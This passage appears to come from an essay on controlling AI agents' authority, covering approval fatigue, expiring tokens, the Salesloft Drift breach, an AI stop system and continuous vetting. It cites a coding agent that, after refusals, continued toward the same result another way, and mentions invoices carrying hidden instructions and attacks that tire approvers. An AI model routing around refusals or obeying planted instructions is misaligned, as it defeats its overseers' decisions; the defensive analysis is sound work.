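Users who turn off prompts can still oversee their agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. Being able to interrupt helps a developer who is watching the screen, but it would help the invoice agent's sponsor much less, because nobody watches an accounts mailbox all day.

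When an agent needs the same permission forty times a week for a good reason, asking each time wastes the user's time, and the user is right to stop answering. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes a more orderly solution. The agent starts with a small baseline of authority and gets more through leases that expire. Each lease carries a penalty that the agent can see when it chooses between actions, and the penalty rises with repeated requests. If legitimate demand persists, the owner can approve a larger baseline. The agent may end up with the same permission that a "don't ask again" click would have given it, but the owner makes that decision separately, rather than while a task is waiting for an answer.

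### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan before it changes any files. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may read plans more carefully, or plans may be wrong more often.

The second explanation is stronger than it first appears because a user can reject a plan just to change it. In Anthropic's documentation, the alternative to approving a plan is "No, keep planning", after which the user tells Claude what to change. Someone who only wants the steps in a different order would choose it. Rejecting a plan is also less disruptive than refusing a command, since refusing a command interrupts a job halfway through and a plan is rejected before any work has started. And some users ask for a plan because they expect to have opinions about it.

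If users read plans more carefully than commands, a company should ask them to approve plans instead of commands, and could treat an approved plan as evidence that someone examined the work. If plans are just wrong more often, reviewing them is still worthwhile, because each minute of reading leads to more corrections. But users might then be paying as little attention to plans as to commands. In that case an approved plan would be poor evidence of safety, because a dangerous step in an otherwise sensible plan would get through about as easily as the planted commands did.

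Anthropic's figures can't separate the two because the tester study had no planted plans. An experiment could separate them by showing half the testers a dangerous step inside a ten-step plan and showing the other half that step as a command.

Until someone runs it, the better argument for reviewing plans is that people can understand them. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) holds that an approval doesn't count if the principal can't understand what they are approving. A plan at least states the purpose of the work, while a developer who sees only the command "python3 setup.py" can't tell what it will do, because the instructions are in a file that the prompt doesn't show.

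Reviewing larger units of work doesn't prevent attention from fading, though. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of this, and the study didn't measure code quality directly. Still, after months of reviewing, these people approved far less readily than users answering command prompts.

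A plan also doesn't restrain the agent by itself. When a user approves one in Claude Code, the session switches to a mode with fewer prompts or none, unless the user chooses to approve each edit by hand. The documentation describes this change of mode but doesn't describe permissions based on the plan's steps. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had asked an agent to change one project but had given it access to the whole workspace. The agent changed other projects too.

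Software therefore has to turn the approved task into limits. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is now practical. Companies settled for giving employees one set of permissions per job because nobody could reset them for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can work out the permissions when someone assigns the work. Another advantage is that the program would set the invoice agent's limits before the agent opened any invoices that might contain hidden instructions.

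For most work, it seems best to review an agent's authority once per task and require separate approval for the few actions that are hard to undo.

### A task that lasts four days

Suppose the company buys a competitor and asks the agent to correct 3,000 supplier records, which will take four days. Approving each edit separately would take 6 hours and 40 minutes at the students' average pace of eight seconds per decision, and by the second hour the approver would probably be approving everything. A single approval on Monday morning would take a minute but would leave the agent with write access until Thursday night, regardless of what it read in the meantime.

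Checkpoints within the task are a reasonable compromise. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) treats their placement as a scheduling problem, in which a check takes the user's time but catches an error before the agent builds further work on it. In a study with 48 participants, 81% preferred checks along the way to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The model minimises time, not the risk of fraud, so a company worried about fraud would also want checks elsewhere, such as before the first edit to any bank account.

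For the supplier records, the agent could submit each day's list in advance, with bank details on a separate page. The approver would make four decisions about ordinary corrections and check each bank account individually. Permission would end each evening, so an approver who had doubts on Tuesday could stop the work by not approving the next list.

### An emergency at night

At two in the morning, while the only approver is asleep, an email reaches the accounts mailbox. A supplier has changed banks and will stop deliveries at six unless the company pays an overdue invoice to the new account.

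Badman and Kosinski describe a "break-glass" route for emergencies, which grants powerful access immediately but briefly, with heavy logging and real-time alerts to people. It makes sense when a production system fails overnight and waiting would do more harm than a mistaken grant. It is poorly suited to this email, because a fraudster would write the same one. If the agent can declare an emergency by itself, anyone who knows the mailbox's address can in effect trigger emergency access by sending it a message.

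The company could instead give the agent emergency powers only to stop things. The agent could hold a payment or freeze a supplier's record without asking, since a clerk can reverse either in the morning. Only a person on call could pay or change bank details in an emergency. The company would occasionally lose a delivery this way, and before deciding it should compare that cost with the cost of keeping someone on call.

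### An agent that writes its own reason

An employee's written reason has some value because the employee may have to defend it later, but an agent can write a fluent reason for any request. For example, it might write, "Supplier gave new bank details on its latest invoice; update needed to avoid a failed payment." That reason could match what the invoice says even if a criminal sent the invoice.

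For programs, Badman and Kosinski instead describe a policy that sets the reason and duration in advance and automatically approves routine requests. The decision then no longer depends on the agent's written justification, but it also uses no new information, because the recorded reason will be the same in December as in March, even if the work ended in June.

The evidence has to come from a source the agent can't write to. The accounting software can supply the number of faulty records for the clean-up, and a clerk can phone the supplier to confirm a new bank account. Zhang and Zhang object to letting an agent's own results widen its authority, and the same objection applies to its explanations. Tomašev and colleagues allow for authorisation by a third party, which would be useful when the sponsor is too busy or too close to the work to check.

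An attacker can also exploit the approver's fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* mentions work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks meant to wear approvers out or to show them harmless-looking summaries. A criminal could send the invoice agent fifty small corrections to a supplier's address and opening hours, then a new account number.

A refusal may not stop an agent from pursuing the same result. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Approvers need a way to specify whether a refusal covers only the requested action or also any other way of reaching that result.

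### Changing a supplier's bank details

Changes to suppliers' bank details suit just-in-time elevation well because they are rare and dangerous. Suppose the company has 400 suppliers and each one changes banks about once every four years. That makes about 100 requests a year, or two a week. If each check takes ten minutes, the checks take about 17 hours a year.

The agent would have no standing permission to edit bank details. When it finds a new account number on an invoice, it files a request showing the supplier, the old and new accounts, and the document that prompted the change. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the approver this kind of detail, including the sources that influenced the agent, and offering choices beyond yes and no. Here the approver could approve the change, refuse it, or refuse it and hold all payments to the supplier.

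Before answering the agent's request to change a supplier's bank account, a clerk phones the supplier on the number already in the company's records, never the one on the invoice. The agent mustn't be able to edit phone numbers without the same check. Otherwise a criminal could get the phone number changed first, which looks harmless, and then answer the clerk's call.

Approval would let the agent make a single edit to one supplier's account field, using exactly the number the clerk confirmed. The accounting software would reject any other number. The permission would expire after that edit or after an hour.

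People could still stop making the calls over time. If all forty subsidiaries are the same size and send their requests to one person, that person gets 4,000 a year, or about 16 every working day. It would be better for a clerk in each subsidiary to handle two a week. The company could also plant a false request every month or so, with an account number that the supplier will deny, to check whether anyone is still calling.

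Payments are harder because Surapani and colleagues also put them among the actions that need the owner's fresh approval. If the agent pays 1,000 invoices a month, approving each one separately would mean nearly fifty prompts per working day, and the clerk would soon be approving them without reading. One daily list is more realistic, with the total at the top and any new payee or missing delivery note marked. The clerk would approve the whole list at once, and the agent could pay only what was on it.

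The agent would always have its two permissions, to read invoices and to read purchase orders. Since it would never have to ask for them, no request would prompt anyone to reconsider them.

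## Short-lived credentials: authority that lapses unless it is reissued

Expiring credentials allow an agent's permissions to be reconsidered regularly, even those it never has to request. The agent's software must get a replacement credential from a server every few minutes or hours, and the server could refuse to issue one. In the simplest arrangement, though, the server checks only the program's identity.

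### How the invoice agent gets a token

The language model takes no part in this. The software around it handles the tokens, and for the invoice agent the exchange could go as follows:

1. The company's hosting platform starts the agent's software and gives it a signed statement of which program it is and where it is running.
2. The software sends the statement to an authorization server, the system that issues tokens, and asks for access to the accounting system.
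3. The server checks the signature, looks up the agent's permissions and issues a token. The token contains the agent's identity, what it may do, which system it may call and an expiry time, say an hour away.
4. The software attaches the token to every call. The accounting system checks the token's signature, scope and expiry time before it carries out the call.
5. Shortly before the hour is up, the software asks for another token.

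For the last step, the software can prove its identity again or present a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used only to obtain new access tokens. A thief who copies the refresh token may be able to keep obtaining access tokens until the refresh token expires or someone revokes it. The same is true of a fixed secret kept in the software's settings if the company skips the first step, and that secret may last for years even though each access token lasts an hour.

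The accounting system can usually check a token without contacting the authorization server. This is quick, and expiry works even when the network is down. But as a result, the accounting system may accept a revoked token until its one-hour lifetime ends.

The server would renew the token even if the vendor had replaced the model or the agent had read an invoice with hidden instructions, because neither event would change the proof of identity.

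### Three clocks

Three separate lengths of time matter: how long the credential lasts, how long the permission behind it lasts, and how long it has been since anyone checked the reasons for the permission. Suppose that on 1 October the company gave the invoice agent permission to edit supplier records, with no end date, and nobody has reviewed it since. The table shows the situation at 10 a.m. on 20 March.

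| Clock | With one-hour tokens | With five-minute tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Life of the current token | Ends by 11 a.m. | Ends by 10:05 a.m. |
| Life of the permission | No end date | No end date |
| Age of the last check of the reasons | 170 days | 170 days |

Neither token lifetime stops the agent from keeping its permission after the clean-up ended on 10 January. To prevent that, the company needs to set an end date on the permission or check again whether the reasons for it still hold.

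Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, gives an example in which an agent's task, an employee's job and a token all end at different times. An auditor finds that the agent read customer data on day 45, although its task had ended on day 10 and the employee involved had left on day 30. The only defence is that the token was valid for 90 days. Kolhe, an executive at Okta, which sells identity software, wants systems to check each token against the question "should it still be used?" as well as checking whether it is valid. Shorter token lifetimes alone wouldn't have helped. With ten-day tokens that renewed automatically, the agent would have read the same data on day 45 using its fifth token.

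### Web certificates

The rules for web certificates set separate limits on two of these clocks. A web certificate is a signed file that links a website's domain name to its encryption key, so a browser can tell whether it has reached the real site. Before issuing one, a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking them to publish a random code there.

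Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on the rules for certificates in the CA/Browser Forum. Their first rules let a certificate last 60 months. In April 2025 they adopted the forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which cuts the maximum from 398 days to 47. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla voted for it, as did 25 certificate authorities, and five authorities abstained. According to DigiCert, one of the authorities, the limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

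The ballot also reduces the limit on how long a certificate authority can reuse its proof that someone controls a domain, from 398 days to 10. Without this limit, an authority could keep issuing short-lived certificates based on a single old check.

The two limits add up. Under the old rules, a certificate authority could issue a certificate based on a domain check made 398 days earlier, and the certificate could then remain valid for another 398 days. The table shows how old the check behind a valid certificate could be under different combinations of the two limits.

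| Certificate life | Reuse of the domain check | Oldest possible check |
|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| 47 days | 398 days | 445 days |
| 398 days | 10 days | 408 days |
| 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

Either cut alone would have left some certificates based on checks more than a year old. If an organisation sets no limit on reuse, as with the invoice agent's tokens, the last column has no maximum, however short-lived the credential is.

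The ballot's main reason is that a certificate records what was true on the day it was issued, and the older it gets, the more likely those facts are to have changed. For example, if a domain lapses and someone else buys it, the previous owner may still hold a working certificate for it. More frequent checks also limit how long a certificate authority's mistakes last.

Another reason for short certificate lifetimes is that revocation works badly on the web. Someone has to report the problem, the certificate authority has to act on it, and the revocation has to reach the browser. Browsers often have to contact an outside service to check whether a certificate has been revoked, and that service may be slow or unavailable, but they can enforce an expiry date by themselves. The forum therefore treats short lifetimes as protection when revocation fails, and keeps revocation for emergencies.

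A 47-day limit means about eight renewals a year for each certificate, so an organisation with 500 certificates would have to make nearly 4,000. UW–Madison's help page *SSL/TLS Certificate* recommends ACME, a protocol that lets software request, renew and revoke certificates without a person. The consultant Richard Hicks notes that by 2029 nearly every new certificate will need a new domain check, but software can do that too. The forum expects the shorter limits to push more organisations to automate. Its rules had long required certificate authorities to revoke some certificates within 24 hours, but many organisations weren't ready to replace one that quickly.

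Automated renewal works well here because software can test control of a domain in seconds. The test doesn't show whether anyone still needs the website, so a server left over from a cancelled project could renew its certificate every 47 days for years. Even under the strictest limits, renewal confirms only control of the domain. The company would have to choose other facts to check before renewing an agent's permissions.

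### Forced password changes

Making a password expire can achieve little when its replacement is based on the old one. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) studied old accounts at a university that had required password changes every three months. Many users had changed only a character or two. For 17% of the accounts, the researchers' method could guess a newer password from an old one in fewer than five tries. With a stolen file of scrambled passwords to test guesses against, it could do so for 41% of accounts within a few seconds each.

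Expiry protects against a thief only if getting the replacement credential requires something the thief doesn't have. An authorization server generates tokens at random, so a thief can't work out the next access token from the last. But if the thief also has the refresh token, the server will issue the next access token on request.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites. Companies connect Drift to other systems, including Salesforce, where many keep customer records. Drift's owner, Salesloft, traced the attack to its account on GitHub, a site for storing code. According to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*, the attackers were in that account from March to June. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift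 to its customers' systems.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the attack, dates the use of these tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attackers exported large amounts of Salesforce data and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Salesloft's alert that day asked customers to reconnect Drift but didn't mention the stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025).

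Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, and reports often give that figure as the number of victims. By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to a follow-up in The Hacker News (2025). The true number is probably between the two, since victims don't always come forward.

Kolhe blames the breach on the tokens' long lifetimes and writes that many were months old. It is hard to tell from the public timeline how much a shorter lifetime would have helped, because Salesloft didn't say when the attackers took the tokens. A 30-day limit would have made tokens taken in June useless by August, provided the attackers couldn't renew them, but it would have made no difference if the tokens were taken on 7 August.

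Tokens that lasted an hour might not have stopped the attackers either. Tyler McLellan, a Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*, said that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attackers access to tokens for any organisation linked to Drift. While that access lasted, they could have collected new tokens as the old ones expired. An hour may also be enough to export a great deal of data.

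Restricting where the tokens worked might have done more. The network addresses that Larsen and colleagues link to the attack include many exit points of Tor, a service that hides a user's location. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers, it would have refused those connections regardless of the token's age. The attackers could still have tried working from inside Drift's cloud environment, but Salesloft would have had a better chance of noticing them there.

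Re-justification would have protected a different group of customers, those that had stopped using Drift but left the connection open, because they would have closed it. A company that used Drift every day would have rightly approved the connection again on 7 August, since it still needed the chat agent. It could still have reduced the damage by limiting the chat agent to the data it needed. The attackers' queries covered support cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities, and some customers may not have needed to give a chat agent access to all four.

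Salesloft could replace the OAuth keys it managed centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves with each provider.

### Tokens with no expiry date

Many organisations don't even set an expiry date on their credentials. Pogorelec (2026), in *99% of repository access tokens never expire*, reports figures from BlueFlag Security, a vendor with an interest in showing that developers' access is poorly controlled. Of the code repository tokens it measured, 99% had no expiry date, 84% allowed changes to the code, and 47% had gone unused for more than 90 days without being revoked, so at least 46% both had no expiry date and had gone unused for that long.

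The 99% may overstate how much work relies on permanent tokens. If BlueFlag counted the tokens that existed at one moment, it would have missed most of the short-lived ones. A company that issues 1,000 one-hour tokens a day has only about 42 active at any given time, but 1,000 permanent tokens stay in the count until someone deletes them. The permanent tokens are still just as risky, since a thief can use one no matter how many short-lived tokens the company issues.

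A company could cancel any token unused for 90 days, which would remove nearly half the tokens in BlueFlag's data without any reviews. But use is only a rough guide to need, so the rule would sometimes cut off a yearly job and would miss any token that a forgotten script still uses.

AI agents add to the problem because they often work through existing accounts. In BlueFlag's data, 68% of the developer and service accounts that agents used had administrator permissions. In six in ten organisations with AI activity, agents used tokens that could copy every repository. An expiry date would limit how long an agent had this access, but until the token expired, the agent could still reach far more code than one task requires.

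### Work that continues after the token stops

Expiry, like revocation, doesn't recall a payment the bank has already accepted. If the invoice agent's token expires at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, and at 9:58 that morning the agent schedules a payment for Friday, the payment still goes out. The same would happen if the agent had scheduled it with a token that lasted only one minute.

The queued message that remains after revocation in Zhu and Wang's example is harder to deal with, because the worker program that reads it runs jobs for two principals. The first principal's agent has also made a reservation with an outside service, like a hotel's hold on a guest's card, and the worker can still complete the reserved action.

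Shutting down the worker would prevent this, but it would also stop the second principal's legitimate jobs, a false revocation. If the worker keeps running, it might finish the first principal's job under the second principal's authority. Zhu and Wang would let a job continue only if the second principal's grant is current and sufficient by itself. The system has to decide this separately for each job and record the change. For all other jobs, the service that carries out the final action has to reject work under the old authority.

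Delegation causes a similar problem. At 9:55 the invoice agent might pass some work to a sub-agent and obtain a 24-hour token for it. Unless the server makes the new token expire no later than the old one, the sub-agent can keep working until the next morning. Zhu and Wang accept that short-lived credentials limit how long authority lasts, but only if every use of that authority, including by sub-agents and queued jobs, goes through the server that issued them.

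Their system also reports that authority has ended only when every registered service has confirmed it. They reject the common assumption that work has stopped if nothing has happened for a while, so if a service can't answer, the result is "indeterminate", however long the controller waits. They tested this with simulated actions on a local system, so the tests show that the method can work but not how often real banks or queues leave work running.

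The company could avoid most of the problem by keeping Friday's payments in its own accounting software until Friday. Just before sending each one, the software would check that the agent still had permission to pay. If the head of accounts payable revoked the permission on Thursday, the payments wouldn't go out. Checking matters more at this point than when the agent schedules the payment, because this is when the money moves.

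### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI built a much faster stop for its own research work, such as training and evaluating models. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), explains the mechanism. A monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if someone has marked it as stopped. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which temporarily stores earlier answers to that check. In effect, each stored "yes" is a credential that lasts about half a minute. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

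Control Room stops the model from producing more output, but it doesn't cancel actions that other systems have already accepted. If the company had a similar stop for the invoice agent, the agent could still make up to four more payments in those 35 seconds, at one every ten seconds, and Friday's scheduled payments would still go out. The company therefore needs a check at the bank as well as a stop at the model.

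The 35 seconds begin when a person or system decides to stop the job, which may be long after the trouble began. In the Drift breach, the stolen tokens were revoked twelve days after their first known use and two days after the last known theft. A faster off switch would have prevented almost none of the theft unless someone had noticed it sooner.

If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until it is working again. This is sensible for research, where an interruption mostly causes delays. A company that pays suppliers has to consider the effects of an interruption more carefully.

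### What a renewal should depend on

A renewal counts as re-justification only if the server can refuse it when a reason for the grant no longer holds. The company could attach a condition to each of the five claims behind the invoice agent's authority.

| Claim | What the server could require before renewing a token |
|---|---|
| The task still exists | The permission's end date hasn't passed and, for the editing permission, faulty records remain |
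| The agent does it well enough | The model and prompt now in use are the ones that passed the latest trial |
| The agent pursues the right aim | Someone has recently sampled its payments and read its notes, and has no unresolved concerns |
| The damage it could do is acceptable | The head of accounts payable has recently confirmed the spending limits |
| Someone answers for it | The named sponsor still works for the company and still has that role |

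The server can easily look up the end date, the model version and the sponsor's employment every hour. A person has to judge the agent's aim and decide how much loss the company can bear, so the server can only check that someone has done this recently. The company has to decide how old that judgement may be, much like the limit on reusing a domain check. If the limit is 90 days and nobody reviews the payments in that time, the server stops renewing the payment token, and within the hour the agent can no longer make payments.

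The condition on the agent's aim is the weakest of the five, because a person can approve a sample of payments without reading it. Planting errors in the sample, as in access reviews, could show whether the person reads it.

The agent also mustn't be able to extend its own authority by keeping a condition true. If it may edit supplier records for as long as any are faulty, it keeps that permission by leaving one uncorrected, by mistake or otherwise. The company can avoid this by setting an end date at the start that the agent can't change. If the clean-up takes longer than expected, someone has to extend the date and can ask why.

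The company should test that the server refuses to renew a token when a condition is no longer met. A year of hourly renewals without a refusal could mean that every reason still held, or that the server never checked the conditions. On a test copy of the system, an administrator could set the number of faulty records to zero, let a review go out of date or change the model, and see whether the server stops issuing tokens each time.

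The company also has to decide what the server does when it can't get an answer, for example because the personnel system is down and can't confirm that the sponsor still works there. Refusing every renewal would stop payments to suppliers, but renewing everything would let anyone who can interrupt the personnel system keep the agent's authority from lapsing. The server could instead renew the two reading permissions as usual and allow payments for one more day while someone fixes the fault. It should immediately refuse to renew the editing permission, because a correction to a supplier's record can wait until morning.

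## Continuous vetting and reviews triggered by events

A server can check whether the number of faulty supplier records has reached zero, but some changes require human judgment. If the vendor replaces the invoice agent's model, for example, a person has to decide whether the agent should still pay invoices. The replacement can trigger that review, so the person doesn't have to wait for the next quarterly one.

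### A review that starts with evidence

An event-triggered review begins when there is evidence that a reason for a grant may have changed. For example, the accounting software's count of faulty records falls to zero on 10 January, eighty days before the next quarterly review. The head of accounts payable then receives a request to confirm whether the agent still needs to edit supplier records.

Event-triggered reviews can require far fewer decisions than very frequent calendar reviews. If the head of accounts payable reviewed the agent's four permissions every working day, they would make about 1,000 decisions a year, nearly all about permissions whose reasons hadn't changed. With event-triggered reviews, they would make none in a year without changes. When a change does trigger a review, the reviewer starts with a specific question instead of a list of permissions.

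In many systems, software checks a few facts very often, and a person reviews the case only when the software finds something. The US government now uses this arrangement, called continuous vetting, for millions of people with security clearances.

### From reinvestigation to record checks

Before continuous vetting, investigators rechecked a clearance holder's background every ten years for a Secret clearance and every five for Top Secret, according to the Defense Department's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*. Backlogs could stretch these intervals. Jones's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* cites a 2017 document that put the Top Secret interval at six years. An arrest soon after one investigation might not come to light until the next.

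By October 2021, the Defense Department had enrolled all of its clearance holders, about 3.6 million people, in continuous vetting. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs the service, searches criminal, terrorism and financial databases as well as public records. A one-page guide from DCSA (2022) describes four steps:

1. The software finds a record and sends DCSA an alert.
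2. DCSA assesses whether the alert is valid and worth investigating.
3. Investigators and adjudicators, the officials who decide clearance cases, gather the facts.
4. An adjudicator upholds, suspends or revokes the clearance.

The second step matters because a database search can produce false hits, for example when a stranger with the same name is arrested. Route Fifty's *DOD launches 'continuous vetting'* (2021) notes that human analysts have to sort these out. Only the first step is continuous, since the others take as long as the people doing them need.

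On 19 May 2026, DCSA (2026) announced that it would no longer require periodic reinvestigations of contractors' staff in national security jobs. These staff must still submit an updated personal questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level. For someone with a Secret clearance, that is twice as often as the old reinvestigation.

DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), the guidance behind the announcement, explains that the questionnaire stayed because current information from the individual makes the automated checks more effective and saves investigators time when they have to find someone. A search under an old name or address can miss a new record. The company would have the same problem if it monitored its invoice agent using an outdated list of the agent's tools.

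At the end of June, DCSA also stopped offering periodic reinvestigations to other agencies, with a few exceptions.

### What the record checks found

The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees the reform, reported in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) for April to June that 78% of the people the government vets were enrolled, up from 74% a quarter earlier. Staff in national security jobs had joined first. Enrolment was 54% among those in "public trust" jobs that don't affect national security. The council rated its progress on managing risk as "poor", partly because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

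An earlier edition from the Performance Accountability Council, covering the end of 2025, gives about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled, or roughly 4.5 a year. An alert is new if nobody, including the person concerned, had already reported the problem. An actionable alert needs a review, but it doesn't establish that the person did anything wrong.

The number of alerts has varied widely. The first two figures in the table come from *Personnel Vetting*, which Czyz (2026) presented to Congress on behalf of its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Jones estimated the others by measuring the bars of an official chart that has no number labels. The same method also reproduced GAO's two figures.

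| Period | Alerts needing review, per quarter | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023) | About 30,000 | Czyz |
| April to June 2025 | Over 100,000 | Czyz |
| July to September 2025 | About 125,000 | Jones |
| October to December 2025 | About 50,000 | Jones |
| January to March 2026 | About 53,000 | Jones |

Clearance holders' behaviour is unlikely to have become four times worse in two years and then suddenly improved. The count also depends on how many people the software covers, which databases it searches and what counts as worth reporting. Jones notes that the council doesn't explain the fall.

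Agencies don't seem to count alerts the same way. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security alone handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter, about ten times Jones's latest figure for DCSA's service. GAO checked continuous-vetting data from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found that 86% of it was inaccurate or incomplete.

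The strongest argument for continuous vetting is that it finds problems sooner. In July 2021, DCSA received an alert about a clearance holder's arrest warrant for attempted murder, one day after the incident. It told the holder's security manager and the police, who arrested the holder, and the holder lost access. A DCSA official said the agency might otherwise not have known until the next reinvestigation, five and a half years later.

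Officials chose this example to promote the programme, so it isn't evidence of what a typical alert achieves. The five and a half years are also a worst case, because the police were already looking for the suspect and an employer would probably hear about an arrest for attempted murder, or at least notice that the employee had stopped coming to work.

DCSA's averages are more useful. It estimates that continuous vetting identifies problems three years earlier for high-risk positions, which include Top Secret, and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones, which include Secret. But if problems were equally likely at any point in a ten-year cycle, the next reinvestigation would be five years away on average, not seven. Late reinvestigations might explain some of the difference, but the council doesn't show how DCSA made the estimate. Both figures seem to assume that nobody would otherwise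 have discovered the problem before the next reinvestigation.

These figures also don't show how many problems the checks miss. In 2017, GAO recommended that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence develop ways to measure whether continuous checks work. According to GAO, the office agreed, but in 2021 it was still putting this off until the system was fully in place. By then most of the people in question were already enrolled, which made it much harder to compare them with similar people under the old system.

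Continuous vetting almost certainly finds arrests and other recorded events sooner than a review every five or ten years, but how much harm this has prevented is unknown.

### More alerts than people can resolve

GAO's 2017 recommendation also called for a plan for handling the extra work continuous checks would create for agencies. Nine years later, that work was piling up. In the spring of 2026, the Performance Accountability Council expected the number of unfinished investigations at DCSA to fall from about 101,000 to below 100,000 by the end of September. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that it instead rose to over 152,000 in the quarter from April to June, up from a low of 98,000 in January.

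The council attributes the increase to alerts that needed further investigation, which tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 during the quarter. It also mentions a surge in requests from the military and other agencies.

The surge in requests seems to have mattered more. By the council's numbers, the 18,000 additional alert cases make up only a third of the total increase of 54,000, although some alert cases may have been added before April. At a committee meeting in September, DCSA officials also attributed the growth largely to demand for initial investigations, according to the careers site ClearanceJobs.

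The size of the backlog is uncertain, because the council's main report for the same quarter shows 121,000 cases instead of 152,000. The 31,000 gap is close to the number of alert cases, so perhaps only one total includes them. Still, it seems clear that alert cases tripled in three months and that DCSA wasn't resolving them as fast as they arrived.

Initial investigations were still getting faster despite the backlog. The longest delays came afterwards, while cases awaited a decision. For contractors' staff seeking a first Top Secret clearance, ClearanceJobs reports an average of 97 days for the investigation and 126 for the decision. For Secret clearances, the averages were 59 and 117 days. These figures cover initial clearances, but cases that begin with an alert also need an adjudicator.

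When changes are easy to detect, the bottleneck therefore becomes the people who review the alerts. Suppose the company's forty invoice agents set off twelve alerts every working day and one employee can resolve ten. After 100 working days, 200 alerts are waiting, and a new one has to wait another 20 working days. Checking for changes every minute instead of every hour would save less than an hour of that wait.

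While a case waits, someone has to decide how much authority to leave in place. Contractors told the committee that unresolved alerts had stopped some employees from moving to new jobs or programmes. Some of the same people were still working in trusted positions. The delay could therefore hold back an innocent employee, or leave an employee with access to secrets when the alert was true.

A known security concern doesn't always lead to an employee's removal from a sensitive position. Newhouse (2026), in *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*, reports that an inspector general found such cases at the immigration service. Homeland Security officials dispute that these employees spent years in national security positions without proper vetting.

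Agencies can shorten the queue in several ways, such as sorting alerts by risk. Homeland Security classed 92% of its alerts as low risk, 6% as medium and 2% as high, and took an average of 13 days to review them. If the company's alerts had the same mix, only about one of its twelve daily alerts would be medium or high risk, and the employee could review it first.

Sending alerts to someone who knows the case would also help. DCSA has had trouble reaching some people because they have changed employers or left their jobs. Contractors asked it to involve their security officers earlier, since those officers usually know who still works for the contractor and how to contact them. The company should likewise send alerts about an invoice agent to the subsidiary that uses it, because a clerk there may know immediately why payments have tripled.

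DCSA is also trying AI for what one official called "little tiny decisions" before a case goes to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). This could clear many simple cases, but the same adjudicators would still decide the difficult ones.

Unlike DCSA, the company can suspend part of an agent's authority without harming anyone's career. If an alert concerns a bank account, the company can immediately block changes to bank details while letting the agent keep reading invoices. A false alarm would then delay a few changes rather than stop all payments, so the company could act before it knew whether the alert was true.

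### Which events should start a review of the agent

Events such as arrests, debts and foreign travel trigger reviews of clearance holders. For the invoice agent, the company needs triggers that bear on the five claims behind the agent's authority. It also has to decide in advance what happens between a trigger and the review.

| Event | Claim in doubt | What happens until someone decides |
|---|---|---|
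| A new model version or prompt | The agent works well enough and pursues the right aim | Clerks approve its payments until it passes the original trial again |
| A new tool or data source, or a change to an existing one | The damage it could do is acceptable | The new function stays off |
| An incident involving any copy of the agent | Its competence, its aim or both | All forty copies lose the ability to change bank details |
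| Unusual activity | Possibly any of the five | The unusual payments wait |
| The sponsor leaves or changes jobs | Someone answers for the agent | A named deputy takes over for one week, then payments stop |
| 3,000 payments since the last review | None in particular | The agent continues, but a review is due within a week |

**A new model version** can easily trigger a review if the company knows about it, but a vendor may change a model without telling its customers. The company can ask for a fixed version that changes only with its consent. It can also have the agent process the same hundred test invoices every night, without making payments, and treat a clear drop in accuracy as a sign that something has changed.

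**A new tool or data source** may arrive through an ordinary software update. The company could record what each of the agent's tools can do and check the tools against that record after every update. This would catch new functions that don't appear in the agent's list of permissions.

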